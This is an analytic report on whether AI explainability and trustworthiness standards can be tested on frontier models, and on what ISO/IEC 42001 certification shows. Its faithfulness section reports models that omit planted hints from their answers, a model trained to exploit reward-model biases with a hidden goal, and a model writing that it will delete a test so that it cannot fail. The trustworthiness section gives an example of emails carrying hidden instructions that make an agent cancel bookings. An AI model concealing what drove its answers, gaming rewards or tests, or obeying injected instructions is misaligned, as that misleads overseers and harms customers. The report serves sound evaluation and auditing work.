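| Multi-step processing | The system works in stages, and each stage uses earlier results | Later stages use the text, possibly with other information |
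| Rationale-based processing | The system selects some evidence and decides from that alone | The decision cannot use anything outside the selected evidence |
| Rationale generation as auxiliary output | The system produces reasons alongside its decision | None guaranteed |

Written reasoning looks most like multi-step processing, because the model produces its answer after the reasoning and can use it. But the model can also use the original question directly, so it may reach the answer without relying on the written steps. Only experiments on the model can show how much the answer depended on those steps.

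None of the headings mentions sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis, two of the main techniques in interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that people can recognise what each one represents. In circuit analysis, researchers trace how parts of a model together produce a particular behaviour. Both techniques meet ISO/IEC's definition of a post hoc method, and ISO/IEC call their list non-exhaustive, so a developer could use either and remain consistent with the specification.

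Text under the more general headings may mention these techniques, but the list of abbreviations suggests that the drafters had other models in mind. It includes convolutional neural networks, which are used mainly for images, but not large language models. An assessor who received a circuit analysis of Larkspur 5 would find no heading specifically about how to judge it.

An annex covers concerns and limitations. In the March 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), its headings include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, information overload, and security and privacy. One section is devoted to "excessive persuasion", including how it interacts with the audience's expertise. This is particularly relevant to frontier models, which can write a convincing explanation for almost any decision. However, the annex is informative, so it adds no requirement to test whether explanations persuade people of falsehoods.

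### ETSI and IEEE on explainable AI

ETSI TS 104 224 contains requirements, mostly for documentation. It describes explicability, ETSI's preferred word for explainability, as being able to "show your working". Developers must document the system's purpose, the source and role of its data, and who is liable for each element. Two assessors could easily agree on whether these items are present.

People might disagree about whether the statement of purpose is good enough. It must be unambiguous, complete and precise, and ETSI adds that it should be impossible to interpret in more than one way. A developer could write such a statement for ETSI's example of a garden camera that identifies animals at night. Larkspur 5's developer would probably need a phrase like "and other tasks", which different readers would interpret differently.

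ETSI also require designers to publish the system's expected accuracy, and recommend using precision and recall. In ETSI's example, a picture contains twelve dogs and ten cats, and the system labels eight animals as dogs, five of them correctly. Precision is the share of "dog" labels that are correct, here 5/8, and recall is the share of dogs that the system found, here 5/12. These are proper metrics, but they measure the system's decisions rather than its explanations, so they do not show why it mistook three cats for dogs. ETSI let the designer choose the required level, so a system with a precision of 10% could conform if the designer documented that figure.

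IEEE 2894 is a guide to an architectural framework for explainable AI, so it can't impose a threshold. The more ambitious IEEE 2976 project would set mandatory and optional requirements for recognising a system as explainable, with separate categories for partial and full explainability. Its scope does not mention a metric or threshold for either category.

### One definition or several?

The main argument for a single definition is that it would let people compare products. ISO/IEC 22989 says that shared concepts help people select suitable systems and judge the quality of products on the market. ITI uses the ISO term for alignment, though it acknowledges that many people use "interpretability" to mean the same thing. When several definitions are available, a supplier can choose one that its product already meets and advertise the product as explainable.

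Others see value in keeping several meanings. *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) describes NIST's glossary of AI terms, which deliberately avoids giving each term a single meaning. The glossary has at least two definitions for 218 of its 511 terms, so that people from different disciplines can see how others use them. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, similarly says that the right type of explanation depends on the context and the audience. For example, a refused applicant wants to know what to change, while an engineer wants to find the fault.

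People who need different explanations don't necessarily need different definitions of explainability. The phrase "a given human audience" in TS 6254 already allows for the differences, as long as whoever claims that a system is explainable also says to whom. A glossary with several meanings helps readers, but an assessor has to know which meaning applies before reaching a verdict. SC 42 has made this harder by departing from its own vocabulary. In TS 6254 it redefined explainability and changed the definition of transparency, so that the provider must have "communicated" information rather than "made available" the same information.

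Accuracy should not vary with the audience in the same way. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes a finding in detail to a colleague and more simply to students. Both descriptions can be accurate. A single definition of explainability could therefore leave the audience and level of detail open but still require every explanation to describe the system accurately.

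If drafters can't agree on that, they could at least require providers to disclose what kind of explanation they offer. A requirement might read: "For each type of explanation, the provider shall state the intended audience, whether the explanation is a rationale or a justification, and how many of 50 people from that audience correctly predicted the effect of a specified change." Assessors could check the statement and repeat the test. The bank would have to label its sentence about low income as a justification, which would warn the applicant that the model's decision may have had a different basis. A provider claiming to offer rationales would need evidence of what affected the model's decisions, and for Larkspur 5 that evidence is much harder to obtain than a comprehension score.

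## Whether an explanation of a frontier model can be tested for truth

Suppose a standard contained this requirement: "The provider shall supply a faithful explanation of the model's output." An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what produced the output. A bank could not meet this requirement by attributing a refusal to the applicant's income if its model had used the postcode. The requirement would rule out justifications, which the definition in ISO/IEC TS 6254 allows, and would make NIST's accuracy principle an obligation.

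Two assessors could apply this clause to a frontier model only if four conditions held:

- **Ground truth.** Somebody knows what produced the output, or assessors accept a substitute measurement.
- **Agreement.** Assessors who work separately reach the same verdict on the same explanation.
- **Coverage.** The method explains enough of what the model does, rather than a few selected cases.
- **Prediction.** The explanation tells people something they need to know, such as how the model will behave in a new case.

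Some checks need none of these. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the law's requirements into a list of things to verify. Its main check for explainability is whether the system provides understandable explanations "using recognised local explanation techniques". Two assessors could probably agree on whether a system passes, but it can pass with false explanations.

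### Substitutes for the true cause

The ground truth for an explanation of a decision tree is the tree itself. Nobody has an equivalent for the imaginary frontier model Larkspur 5, so researchers use substitutes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several and calls them "inequivalent". Two common ones are *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*. Comprehensiveness measures how much the result changes when researchers remove the factors an explanation names, and sufficiency measures the change when they keep only those factors.

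These can conflict. The bank's scoring model gave an applicant a risk score of 80, and the bank refuses anyone above 70. Suppose the explanation is "high debts".

| Test | Debts | Payment history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Applicant's | Applicant's | 80 | Refuse |
| Comprehensiveness | Typical | Applicant's | 30 | Approve |
| Sufficiency | Applicant's | Typical | 50 | Approve |

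Removing the debts makes the refusal disappear, which supports the explanation. But the debts alone do not produce a refusal, which counts against it. Both calculations are correct. A clause that requires a "faithful" explanation without specifying how to measure faithfulness lets the provider choose a test that its explanations pass.

Another way to test an explanation is to introduce a known cause of the model's answer. Researchers have done this mainly with *chains of thought*, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

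*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint, such as a professor's opinion or metadata that seemed to give away the answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. When they switched, they acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young reports that an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which used the same types of hint, found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

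A keyword search also found that the chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in about 28.6%. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence but suppress it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a customer who sees only the answer usually does not learn about the hint.

These results are good evidence that chains of thought often omit a real cause. They are weaker evidence about whether the rest of the text is accurate, because a chain of thought can mention the hint and still be wrong about everything else. Acknowledgment rates also depend on the type of hint. Young describes a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A provider that chose the hints could therefore largely determine its own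 score.

Laboratories check a scale with known weights and then trust it with unknown ones. Hint tests could validate a model's explanations in the same way if models reported planted and natural causes equally well, but nobody can check that directly because the natural causes are unknown. A model that learns during training to mention hints from professors and metadata might still fail to mention that an applicant's postcode influenced its decision.

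### How far assessors agree

Even with a planted cause, somebody has to decide whether the text acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave the same 10,276 cases to three automated judges:

- A keyword search looked for phrases such as "the professor suggested". It rated 74.4% of the cases faithful.
- A pipeline started with the same search and sent the remaining cases to three language models, which voted. It rated 82.6% faithful.
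- Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer. It rated 69.7% faithful.

The overall rates hide larger disagreements. In the 2,034 cases where the hint appealed to somebody's opinion, the pipeline rated about 97% faithful and Claude about 54%. Two judges with those rates would agree on 53.7% of cases by chance alone (0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461). They actually agreed on 56.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

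(0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1. The highest value for any type of hint was 0.42.

The choice of judge would change which models conform. If a standard required models to acknowledge at least 75% of the hints that changed their answers, eight of the 12 models would pass under the pipeline and four under Claude, with different results for six. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude, with 68.3%.

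However, most of this disagreement seems to come from the definition of "faithful" rather than carelessness. Among the appeals to opinion, the pipeline judged 883 cases faithful that Claude did not, and Claude judged two faithful that the pipeline did not. Suppose a model writes, "The professor suggested B, but I'll work it out myself," and then chooses B. Drafters could decide whether mentioning a hint but denying reliance on it counts as faithful, and could name one judge for everybody to use. Assessors would then agree much more often, though the shared judge could still be wrong.

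**Features.** Some researchers examine the model's internal activity to avoid relying on its own account. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. A single number often responds to several unrelated subjects, so reading the numbers one at a time explains little. Sparse autoencoders rewrite the vector as a combination of features, such as one for percentages and one for legal citations.

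If **h** is the activation vector, the autoencoder computes feature strengths **z** and then a reconstruction **ĥ**:

**z** = σ(W₁**h** + b₁)

**ĥ** = W₂**z** + b₂

The function σ sets most feature strengths to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make **ĥ** as close as possible to **h** while keeping few features active. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Researchers can compare two features by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The studies below generally count two features as the same if the cosine is at least 0.7.

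If autoencoders reveal the features that a model really uses, two assessors who each train an autoencoder on Larkspur 5 should find much the same features.

| Study | Model | What differed | Features in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 5 million or 500 million tokens of data | 2.2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 50 million or 500 million tokens of data | 28.9% |
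| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Random starting values | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Random starting values | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Random starting values | About 75% |

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, shows why an autoencoder's overall performance is a poor guide to its features. Autoencoders trained on 25 or 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) generally reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but most of their features did not closely match that autoencoder's features. The matching method paired one feature that responded to medical words with another that responded to mathematical expressions and code, although the two were only moderately similar. The figures in the table are for one type of autoencoder. Another type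 did better, with 47.3% of features in common at 50 million tokens.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in the random numbers from which training starts. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features still had clear meanings, so an assessor can't identify them by looking for features that make no sense. Larger autoencoders had less in common, which is discouraging for work on frontier models. Paulo and Belrose conclude that features are a useful way to divide up the model's activity, not a complete list of what it "truly" uses.

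Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a good reply to part of this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. Removing the stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing even four times as many unstable features. The unstable features also fell within similar regions of the activity each time, even though the individual features differed.

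A standard could therefore tell assessors to train several autoencoders and use only the features that reappear. This should improve agreement, but GPT-2 is much smaller than current frontier models, and a feature that reappears can still be mislabeled. Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial case in which they knew the true features. When features were packed into a small region, the autoencoders recovered the region but not the individual features.

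*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that feature analysis describes activation vectors in isolation. Circuit analysis follows the computation across layers, which is closer to what the imaginary clause would require, but one behaviour can have many circuits.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this in different ways, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tried every possible part of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, about 536 different series of logical steps fitted the activity of each of these parts. This gave roughly 45,500 explanations of the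 network, most of them incompatible with one another.

In further experiments, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so the problem may be smaller in models that do many things. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks may not represent language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

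They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Scientists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. An engineer may be satisfied with any explanation that correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes the model. The imaginary clause does not allow this, because "faithful" implies that only one account is true. Drafters who want only correct predictions should require those instead.

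### How much an explanation covers

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered particular prompts. Their *attribution graphs* connect the features that contributed to an answer. The method has five main steps:

1. Train a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the original's neurons.
2. Run one prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature affects other features and the output.
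3. Add "error nodes" for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce.
4. Remove minor contributions and group related features by hand.
5. Suppress or replace a group of features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers swapped the "Texas" features for "California" ones, the model output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step was real, because they made the change in the original model rather than in the replacement model.

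Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even in those cases they captured a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method does not explain how the model's attention layers determine which information moves between words, and nobody can interpret the error nodes, which represent the computation the method fails to capture. The researchers published their successes and describe them as a biased sample.

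A success rate of a quarter is impressive for research on systems whose workings were almost entirely unknown, but it would be a serious problem under a clause that applies to every output. If the same rate applied to a bank that made 10,000 decisions a month, the bank could explain about 2,500 of them, though nobody knows whether the rate would hold there. The figure is for a lightweight model from 2024, and another laboratory could not repeat the measurement because it rests on the researchers' own judgement of what was satisfying, on prompts they selected.

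Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, reports that researchers from five organisations have collaborated to replicate and extend this work. That makes it more likely that an assessor outside Anthropic could use the method. But two assessors might still simplify the same graph differently, since each would have to decide which features to group together.

An explanation of how a model handles one request may also not apply to a similar request. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found for different versions of one task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. A circuit that explains how Larkspur 5 reads a payslip in one layout may therefore not explain how it reads one in another layout. Any claim about which inputs an explanation covers needs to specify their range, and the assessor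 needs to sample from across that range.

Closed models are harder to test because outsiders can't record their internal activity. One workaround is to analyse an open model that behaves similarly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests this by measuring which parts of a prompt influence each model's answer. The researchers ran every model five more times on 3,270 prompts and found that random variation between runs explained almost none of the disagreement between models. The disagreement mostly reflected real differences in what influenced them, so an explanation of the open model can be accurate and still be wrong about the closed one. Assessors of Larkspur 5 would therefore need access to the model itself.

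### What an explanation predicts

A regulator or customer usually wants an explanation to help answer another question, such as whether the model discriminates or has an aim its developer didn't intend. An explanation such as "The model refused the loan because its score was above 70" can be true and still be no help in answering it.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with a planted hidden goal. Researchers had trained it to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. For example, it tended to follow a poem with a rhyme about having written it. Features related to these biases were active whenever the model acted as an assistant, even in unrelated conversations. Suppressing these features reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to about 12%.

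In another conversation, about law schools, 42% of 50 sampled continuations told the user to call emergency services if they saw a crime, and 56% urged the user to vote. Suppressing the features for the hidden goal reduced these shares to 6% and 0%. In a third case, where the model recommended putting chocolate in soup, most of the influence came through other features, so someone who examined only the hidden-goal features would have missed much of the cause.

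These experiments show that the features affected the behaviour. But the researchers knew which biases the model had learned, so the experiments don't show how often an assessor would find a hidden goal without knowing what to look for. Testing that requires a blind audit, in which one team plants goals in some models and a second team tries to identify which ones. The audit would measure how often the second team misses a planted goal and how often it reports one that isn't there, and a standard could use both rates.

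The less often an audit misses hidden goals, the more reassuring a clean result is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Larkspur 5 has a hidden goal, and the audit never raises a false alarm.

| Share of hidden goals the audit finds | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

In the first row, the probability that the model has a hidden goal and the audit misses it is 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07, and the probability that it has no hidden goal is 0.90. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden goal is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.90), or 7.2%, only slightly below the original 10%. Lindsey and colleagues judge their own method to be similarly limited. They say that finding no problem would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking the model safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed one.

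Simpler methods may predict some behaviour well without explaining it. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports that probes could predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a planted hint. The probes did as well as a language model that read the entire chain of thought. An assessor could measure a probe's error rate fairly easily, but a probe does not show how the model uses the information, so it would not satisfy a clause that requires an explanation.

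Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that chains of thought can still help people detect unsafe behaviour even if they don't mirror the model's computation. If a model writes "I'll delete the test so that it can't fail", its supervisor has good reason to intervene, whatever else the text leaves out. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence of safe behaviour than its presence is of unsafe behaviour. The argument supports reading chains of thought, but not certifying them as faithful.

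Engineers do not yet accept mechanistic explanations of many AI systems as proof of safety, so Bisconti and Galisai would support safety claims with empirical tests, statistics and an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. An attribution graph could be part of that evidence. An engineer might use the graph to find a suspicious feature, then run thousands of ordinary tests on the behaviour the feature seems to control. If the graph was wrong, the tests would probably reveal it.

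### A narrower clause

Drafters can still write a testable requirement about explanations by addressing how well a particular method performs on particular tests, rather than whether an explanation is faithful in general.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. The second condition rules out tests that draw conclusions from how the model reacts to an email with half its words deleted.

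A redrafted clause could read:

> For each explanation method it offers, the provider shall:
>
> (a) name the method, its version and its settings;
>
> (b) apply it to 1,000 requests the assessor draws at random from the declared use, and report how many receive an explanation;
>
> (c) change the main factor each explanation names, as described in Annex A, and report how often the output changes as the explanation predicts;
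>
> (d) apply the method to 200 cases in which an added hint changed the answer and 200 in which it did not, as described in Annex B, and report how often the explanation omits a hint that changed the answer or gives as a reason a hint that did not; and
>
> (e) repeat steps (b) to (d) five times and report the range of each result.

Annex A would specify realistic substitutions, such as replacing one applicant's income with another's. It would also require each explanation to come with a definite prediction, such as "with typical debts, the model would approve this loan". Annex B would supply the hints, specify who or what judges whether an explanation gives a hint as a reason, and include worked examples of borderline cases.

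Suppose Larkspur 5's developer reports these results for loan decisions:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests that received an explanation | 600 of 1,000 |
| Correct predictions | 540 of 600 |
| Explanations that omitted a hint that changed the answer | 70 of 200 |
| Explanations that blamed a hint that did not change the answer | 10 of 200 |

The developer could advertise that its explanations are 90% accurate, since 540 of 600 predictions were right. But the method predicted correctly for only 54% of all requests and missed 35% of the known causes. Requiring all four figures makes it harder to hide weak results.

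The redraft does much better on the five questions for an operationalizable definition:

| Question | "A faithful explanation" | The redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An explanation of any kind | A named method, version and range of uses |
| Procedure | None | Steps (b) to (e) and the two annexes |
| Criterion | None | A complete and correct report, plus any minimum scores set by a profile |
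| Agreement | Unlikely | Likely, but the drafters should check with an interlaboratory trial |
| Validity | Unknown | Partial, for the changes and hints tested |

Sampling alone would produce small differences between assessors. With 540 correct predictions out of 600, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%. Two laboratories with different samples would almost always agree that the method meets an 80% minimum, but could easily disagree about whether it meets a 90% minimum. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that standards require confidence intervals for safety-relevant measurements, and that laboratories report how much results vary between runs and between hardware configurations. They also suggest that providers publish which functions the evaluation covered and which interactions nobody has tested. This clause could easily include these recommendations.

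A profile would have to set minimum scores, because a provider could otherwise conform by truthfully reporting very poor results. This matters most for health and safety, where ISO/IEC's drafting rules do not let a standard merely require suppliers to state their figures. Drafters might accept a method that explains 60% of lending decisions if a person reviews the rest, but reject the same arrangement for medical diagnosis.

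Providers could also train their models to do well on the test. If the hints in Annex B were public, a model could learn to mention only those hints. Assessors would need to keep some types of hint secret, replace them regularly, and show that the new hints were about as difficult as the old ones.

The harder limitation is that the clause measures a method's average performance, while an applicant receives one explanation. Even if nine out of ten predictions are right, the applicant doesn't know whether theirs is one of them. For an important decision, the bank could run the test in Annex A on the applicant's own case and include the result in the explanation: "We changed your debts to a typical amount, and the model approved the loan." That sentence doesn't describe the model's internal computation or rule out other causes, but another assessor with access to the same version of the model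 could check whether it is true.

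## Trustworthiness and what certification shows

A bank that could check every explanation of a refused loan would still want to know how often its model makes mistakes and whether an attacker could manipulate it. Standards bodies group these and other properties under the name *trustworthiness*. They have not agreed on a way to certify that a frontier model has all of them, but companies can obtain certificates for how they manage AI, and some present these as evidence about their products.

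### What ISO/IEC and NIST mean by trustworthiness

ISO/IEC's 2022 Technical Specification *Trustworthiness* (TS 5723) defines the word as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". SC 42's 2020 Technical Report on trustworthiness in AI (TR 24028) has the same definition. Notes in TS 5723 add that organisations can be trustworthy as well as products, that the relevant characteristics depend on context, and that "verifiable" covers measurement and other objective evidence.

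The notes list 15 characteristics as examples, including transparency but not explainability. NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, some of which are pairs, include both transparency and explainability.

| NIST characteristic | Closest examples in TS 5723 |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Accuracy, reliability, robustness |
| Safe | Safety |
| Secure and resilient | Security, resilience, integrity, availability |
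| Accountable and transparent | Accountability, transparency |
| Explainable and interpretable | None |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | None |

NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. It relates accountability and transparency to every other characteristic because people can hardly tell whether an opaque system is accurate or fair, though a transparent system can still be inaccurate and unfair.

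TS 5723 has two definitions of transparency, and neither matches the one in ISO/IEC 22989. For information, it means an "open, comprehensive, accessible, clear and understandable presentation", so a report that nobody can follow would not count. For systems, it means a property that implies "openness and accountability", and TS 5723 defines accountability as being answerable for actions and decisions. According to *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a comparison of terms across standards, TR 24028 defines accountability as being able to trace an entity's actions uniquely to it. The log of the travel company's agent would meet that definition by tracing the wrong hotel cancellation to the agent, even if nobody at the company answered the customer's complaint.

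NIST's list of characteristics may change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a notice that it is being revised. The project's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, also lists a planned profile for critical infrastructure, and NIST released a concept note for it in April 2026. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Fairness is the characteristic most likely to be affected by this instruction, because NIST currently explains it partly in terms of equity. A contract that refers to "NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI" should therefore specify version 1.0.

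### Trustworthy or merely trusted

Trusting a system means being willing to rely on it, whether or not it deserves that reliance. NIST expects better risk management to make systems more trustworthy and, in turn, to increase public trust, but people can also trust a system for other reasons. For example, a chatbot that writes confidently may gain more trust than a more accurate one that often expresses uncertainty.

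The ISO/IEC definition makes this distinction harder to keep, because it makes trustworthiness depend on what people expect. Suppose the imaginary frontier model Larkspur 5 invents one legal citation in 20. It meets its customers' expectations if they expect about that many errors and tests confirm the rate. If an advertisement then convinces them that it never invents citations, the same model falls short of their expectations, and its developer could make it "trustworthy" again by correcting the advertisement.

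People who know a tool's limits can use it more safely, but low expectations don't improve a bad model. NIST's list depends less on expectations, because an inaccurate model falls short on validity whatever its customers expect.

### Why there is no single verdict

Stakeholders also expect different things from the same system. A bank wants Larkspur 5 to identify people who won't repay, an applicant wants a fair decision and a true reason for it, and a regulator wants evidence that the bank doesn't discriminate. The ISO/IEC definition has no rule for a model that meets the bank's expectations but not the applicant's. It may also be impossible to verify that the reason given to the applicant is true, because tests of explanations are still immature.

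Even assessors who agreed on what to measure would have to combine the results. In this invented comparison, each model has three scores out of 10:

| Model | Accuracy | Security | Transparency | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur 5 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| A rival | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Larkspur 5 has the better average, but its lowest score is below the rival's. If transparency counted for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each, the models would tie at 6. Neither TS 5723 nor NIST's framework sets weights. NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which favours the rival. But it accepts that not every characteristic applies in every setting, so Larkspur 5's developer could argue that transparency matters little for its product.

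Some characteristics of trustworthiness conflict directly. Suppose the travel agent's developer sends it 1,000 test emails containing hidden instructions, and 12 make it cancel a booking. Both a hotel group considering the agent and an attacker would want to know about these failures.

| What the developer publishes | What the hotel group can do | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 emails | Repeat the attacks itself | Attacks that work until the developer fixes them |
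| The failure rate and the general types of attack | Compare products, if other developers ran similar tests | Some idea of where to start |
| Nothing, but a regulator gets the full results | Rely on the regulator | Almost nothing |

The word "comprehensive" in TS 5723's definition of transparent information favours publishing all 12 emails, but the document also defines security as resistance to intentional and unauthorised acts that would harm a system, which favours publishing nothing. The middle option is probably best in most cases, and the developer could also release the emails later, once they no longer work, or show them to the hotel group in confidence. The conflict is often smaller than it looks because a developer can choose when to disclose something and to whom.

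Still, neither document gives assessors a basis for rejecting a different choice. NIST acknowledges that analysing a trade-off does not settle how to resolve it, and wants organisations to resolve it in a transparent and justifiable way. Two assessors could easily agree on whether the developer had written down its reasons but might disagree on whether those reasons were good.

### The quality model in ISO/IEC 25059

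ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) breaks the quality of an AI system into separate properties. It extends a general software quality model with properties that matter especially for AI, including robustness, transparency, user controllability, and intervenability (roughly, whether an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm). *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (Sankaran, 2025) describes such quality models as evaluation criteria that help organisations meet legal and ethical demands.

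The model is useful as a checklist, because a buyer who specifies accuracy and speed may notice that they forgot intervenability. However, it has no pass marks, and ISO and IEC publish measures for this family of standards in separate documents.

The definitions of robustness show why the measures matter. ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under "any" circumstances, which no system could do if assessors took the word literally. TS 5723 changes this to "a variety of" circumstances, a requirement almost any system could meet. Suppose Larkspur 5 reads 96% of clear payslips correctly but only 88% of blurred ones. To decide whether it has maintained its performance, assessors need to know how blurred the test images should be and how large a drop is acceptable, both of which a profile for banks could specify.

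### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) instead sets requirements for an organisation's *AI management system*. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describes this as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for responsible AI, together with the processes for achieving them.

365agents, a certified company that sells AI voice agents, lists the subjects of the standard's controls in its *ISO/IEC 42001*. They include responsibilities within the organisation, the assessment of an AI system's impacts, its life cycle, data, suppliers and customers, and information for interested parties. There are 38 controls, but the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. An organisation selects the controls that suit its risks and records its choices, with reasons, in a Statement of Applicability.

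An auditor at Larkspur 5's developer might ask for the risk assessment of version 5.1.0, the name of the person who approved it, and proof that somebody followed up on a failed test. The auditor would probably also interview staff to see whether they follow the written procedure, and could do all of this without running the model.

The controls on information work the same way. They require an organisation to determine what information users need and provide it, to give people a way of reporting harm, and to plan how it will tell users about incidents. If a developer decides users need error rates for each language, the auditor can check whether it published them. The auditor can question a decision to leave them out, but has no fixed list of disclosures to enforce. ISO/IEC 12792 also leaves the organisation to decide what information users need.

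Auditors look at samples, so they can miss problems. Because of this limitation, EY CertifyPoint warns on its certificate for a quality management system at Google that it does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". Its certificate for energy management at Google carries the same warning (EY CertifyPoint, 2023). Neither certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, but the reasoning applies to any management system that auditors assess from samples.

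### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification for "our AI management system". Schellman, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate. Accreditation means that the board has checked Schellman's competence to certify.

Anthropic's announcement describes the certificate as independent validation of a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. It lists testing and monitoring to verify that systems behave as intended, and measures to give "appropriate information to users and stakeholders", among the framework's main elements. The announcement doesn't identify any model that Schellman examined or report any test results.

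Later references to the certificate are no more specific. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a public register entry dated 21 October 2025, describes the standard but does not mention any model. Anthropic includes the standard in a list of credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work. In a separate account of its safety work, Anthropic rightly lists pre-release model testing and external certification as different items.

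The certificate is therefore good evidence that Anthropic had organised procedures for managing AI risks when Schellman audited it, but weak evidence about any particular Claude model. A buyer can reasonably infer that somebody was responsible for assessing the model's risks, but not how large those risks were or how much anyone understood about the model's reasoning.

ISO/IEC 42001 certifications last three years, with a smaller "surveillance" audit each year, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*. A frontier developer can release several models between audits, and the certificate can remain valid throughout because it covers the procedures the developer is supposed to apply to each new model.

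Other companies do name products. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certification in November 2024 and lists four services.

| Company | What the certification covers, in the company's description |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat |
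| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe |

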